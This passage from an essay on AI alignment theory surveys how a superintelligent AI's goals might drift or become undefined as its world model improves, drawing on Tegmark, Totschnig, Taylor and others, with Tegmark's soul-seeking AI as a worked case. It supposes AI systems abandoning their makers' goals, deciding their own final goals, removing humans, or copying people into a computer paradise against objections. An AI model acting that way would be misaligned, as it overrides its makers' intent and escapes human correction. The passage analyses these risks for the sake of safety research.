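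The AI researcher Kaj Sotala drew on both approaches. He was at MIRI when he and Roman Yampolskiy published *Responses to Catastrophic AGI Risk* (2015), a survey of proposals for making AGI safe. For the long term, they favoured both value learning, which MIRI was studying, and human-like architectures of the kind Goertzel wanted to build. In *Defining Human Values for Value Learners* (2016), Sotala argued that a list of preferences does not adequately define human values. He described values as mental representations that carry a good or bad feeling that varies with context.

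If Sotala is right, a change of world model changes the things a person's feelings are attached to. To predict what Fred would value after losing his belief in celestial beings, an AI would need to know how human feelings pass from an old concept to a new one, information that a list of his present preferences doesn't contain. This supports Yudkowsky's use of psychology where de Blanc used structure. It also supports the critics' view that human values and human understanding develop together, though it doesn't show that the process reliably leads to good results.

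### Whether there is a correct translation

In *Friendly Artificial Intelligence* (2014), the MIT physicist Max Tegmark raises the possibility that a goal has no right successor for any standard to find. He agrees that an AI has a reason to keep its goal, but adds that it also has a reason to improve its world model, and a better model may show that the goal was "misguided, meaningless or even undefined". In his view, only goals stated in physical quantities, such as energy, entropy or arrangements of particles, are guaranteed to stay well defined.

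He finds no goal of this kind that anyone should want. A closed physical system already tends towards maximum entropy, which without gravity ends in a uniform, unchanging universe. He asks whether maximising the amount of consciousness would be better, if that means preferring ten billion people in unbearable suffering to nine billion happy ones. He also doubts that humans are the best solution to any well-defined problem in physics, so an AI pursuing such a goal could do better by removing them. Words like "good" and "meaningful" come from human evolution, and a superintelligence may not be able to define them rigorously. Most possible arrangements of particles contain no people, planets or stars, and nobody knows how good those would be.

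Tegmark asks for more precision than many goals need. The heating agent can keep a room warm even if its goal is undefined for universes without rooms. Such gaps matter more for a superintelligence, which could bring about arrangements of matter that no human has ever thought about. Physical quantities are also a less secure basis for goals than he suggests. Mass seemed as well defined as energy until relativity gave physicists two ways to define it, and Tegmark himself notes that they don't yet know all the laws of physics.

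He also argues that an AI might come to understand its goal and stop caring about it. People understand that evolution shaped them to pass on their genes, yet they use contraceptives. Similarly, an AI that understood how its makers had shaped it might find their goal banal. But people who use contraceptives never cared about spreading genes as such, so they have not abandoned a goal of their own. They are loyal, as Tegmark says, to their feelings. The comparison therefore fits an AI whose training left it caring about something other than its makers' goal, but it fits badly if the AI chooses its actions using the goal its makers wrote.

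Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician, assessed this challenge in *Challenges to the Omohundro–Bostrom Framework for AI Motivations* (2019), along with objections from moral realism and from the messiness of human motivation. He thought these criticisms called for more rigorous foundations and for caution about predictions based on Omohundro's and Bostrom's arguments, but were far from conclusive. That seems fair to Tegmark's paper, which shows that a goal might become undefined but gives no reason to think that all human goals will.

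*Fully Autonomous AI* (2020), by the philosopher Wolfhart Totschnig, went further and argued that a general AI might well modify its final goal as its understanding of the world developed. Engineers call a machine autonomous if it pursues its goal without human guidance, whereas philosophers usually mean the ability to decide for oneself what to pursue. Many writers on AI risk deny that a machine could rationally change its final goal, because giving up a goal does not serve it. Totschnig thought this argument rested on doubtful assumptions about what goals are. An undefined goal is the best case for his view, since it gives the AI no reason to reject any replacement, but it also gives no reason to choose a particular one. An AI that decides for itself may be autonomous in the philosophers' sense and still choose a goal that is terrible for everyone else.

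Jessica Taylor, the first author of MIRI's second research agenda, raised a similar doubt after leaving the institute. *The Obliqueness Thesis* (2024) rejects a strong form of the orthogonality thesis, which holds that giving a highly intelligent agent a particular goal adds no difficulty beyond that of the goal itself. It also rejects what Taylor calls diagonality, the view that all minds converge on the same final goals as they become more intelligent. She thinks that greater intelligence changes values without making them all the same, and that real minds do not divide neatly into beliefs that improve and values that stay fixed.

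One of Taylor's arguments is based on ontological crises. More intelligent agents adopt more realistic ontologies, and goals depend on ontologies, so intelligence and goals are connected. An agent could translate its goals perfectly if its new model agreed with the old one and only added detail, but Taylor says this is not what happened in physics. Someone who believes a house has four rooms connected in one way, and then finds more rooms connected differently, has to distort one floor plan to match it with the other. A designer could choose a measure of distortion and look for the translation that minimizes it, as de Blanc in effect did. But Taylor sees the choice of measure as more like a preference than something reason can settle.

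Her point about beliefs and values bears on drift. Suppose one woman thinks rain and sun equally likely. She values an umbrella at 2 if it rains, sunglasses at 1 if it is sunny, and the wrong item at 0. The umbrella has an expected utility of 1 and the sunglasses 0.5. A second woman thinks rain twice as likely as sun, but values an umbrella in the rain at only 1, the same as sunglasses in the sun. Her expected utilities are two thirds and one third. Both women rate the umbrella twice as highly as the sunglasses, so they will choose alike even if someone offers them a gamble between the two items. An observer who saw only their choices could not tell which beliefs and values each had.

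If an AI acts differently after learning something, its behaviour alone may not show whether its values have changed. Evidence from inside the system could help, for instance if researchers could read its predictions separately from its evaluations, but Taylor doubts that advanced minds will keep the two separate.

Wei Dai replied that the failure to find a good translation so far is weak evidence that none exists. In his 2012 post he had hoped for a general algorithm that could translate an agent's values from any ontology to any other, and he still could not rule one out. He therefore wanted humanity to keep its options open, perhaps by pausing AI development. Taylor said she would change her mind if someone found a satisfactory solution. Until then, she advised people to think about modest increases in intelligence and reduce value drift at each one, without expecting their preferences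 to survive many changes of ontology. She compared influencing the far future to steering a boat in a current, where ignoring the current is as useless as not steering.

How strongly intelligence influences values is unknown. Taylor guessed that the two are only three degrees apart, which would mean that intelligence nearly determines values, but she admitted it was unclear what question this answered. A commenter guessed 60 degrees. A later critic objected that a theory of obliqueness is meaningless unless it specifies the angles. He thought researchers could go on treating intelligence and values as independent, much as gunners treat the three dimensions of space as perpendicular, although under general relativity they are not quite. That would be sensible if the error were as small as it is in gunnery, but Taylor denies that it is, and neither of them has measured it.

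### The AI that finds no souls

Tegmark imagines an AI with the goal of getting as many human souls as possible into heaven. At first it encourages compassion and church attendance. Once it understands people completely in scientific terms, it finds that there are no souls. This is harder than the case of diamond, which turned out to consist of smaller parts but does exist.

The AI might go on building churches because it still assigns a tiny probability to souls existing. It might give up on heaven and promote kindness for its own sake. Or it might decide that a soul is the pattern of a person's mind, and copy everyone into a paradise that runs on computers.

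Under the old goal as written, only the churches are acceptable, because the tiny chance that souls exist determines the choice, as the chance of fundamental carbon did for the diamond-maker. The AI's goal has not changed, but makers who had themselves stopped believing in souls would hardly call this a success. A human believer in the same position would probably turn to kindness because she already valued it for its own sake, whereas the AI valued it only as a means.

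Under CEV, an AI would treat the request to save souls as it treats Fred's request for box A. It would work out what the people who made the request would want if they knew there were no souls. Perhaps they wanted their loved ones to be safe and happy, and kindness would help achieve that. Some might welcome the computer paradise, while others would regard it as mass murder. Yudkowsky mentions that people might not want a machine without an immortal soul to predict their wishes, in which case the attempt should fail early and harmlessly.

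Goertzel's thesis does not cover Tegmark's AI, because a single goal about souls is not a human value system. If its teachers had instead raised it as a believer among believers, it might still fail the condition about substrate independence, since someone who thinks that an immaterial soul makes a person may deny that a copy is the same person. If it met that condition, whether it fit the thesis would depend on what such believers become when they improve themselves. Suppose 60 per cent of their communities would settle on kindness, 30 per cent on the computer paradise, and 10 per cent on continuing to build churches. An AGI with the same odds would fit the thesis, whichever of the three it chose. If individual people's extrapolated wishes were divided in the same proportions, an AI following CEV would have strong reason not to copy anyone who objected.

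Tegmark thought the computer paradise might be the easiest of the three to define physically, but that this would not make it desirable, and that "kindness" might lose its meaning too as the AI learned more. Taylor's argument implies that none of the three is the one correct translation of the old goal. Turning souls into mental patterns keeps the idea of a life after death but loses God and judgement, while turning to kindness does roughly the reverse. In a later exchange, she agreed that a mind has to make free choices at each such crisis, including choices about what to be.

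If the choice is partly free, it matters who makes it and who can reverse it. Totschnig's autonomous AI would decide for itself. Yudkowsky would leave the decision to humanity's extrapolated wishes, perhaps with a Last Judge who could veto it. Goertzel's safeguard for self-improving humans is a group of peers who can undo a change that violates their shared values. But in the computer paradise case, those peers might already be inside by the time they were asked, and might have new values and no wish to leave.
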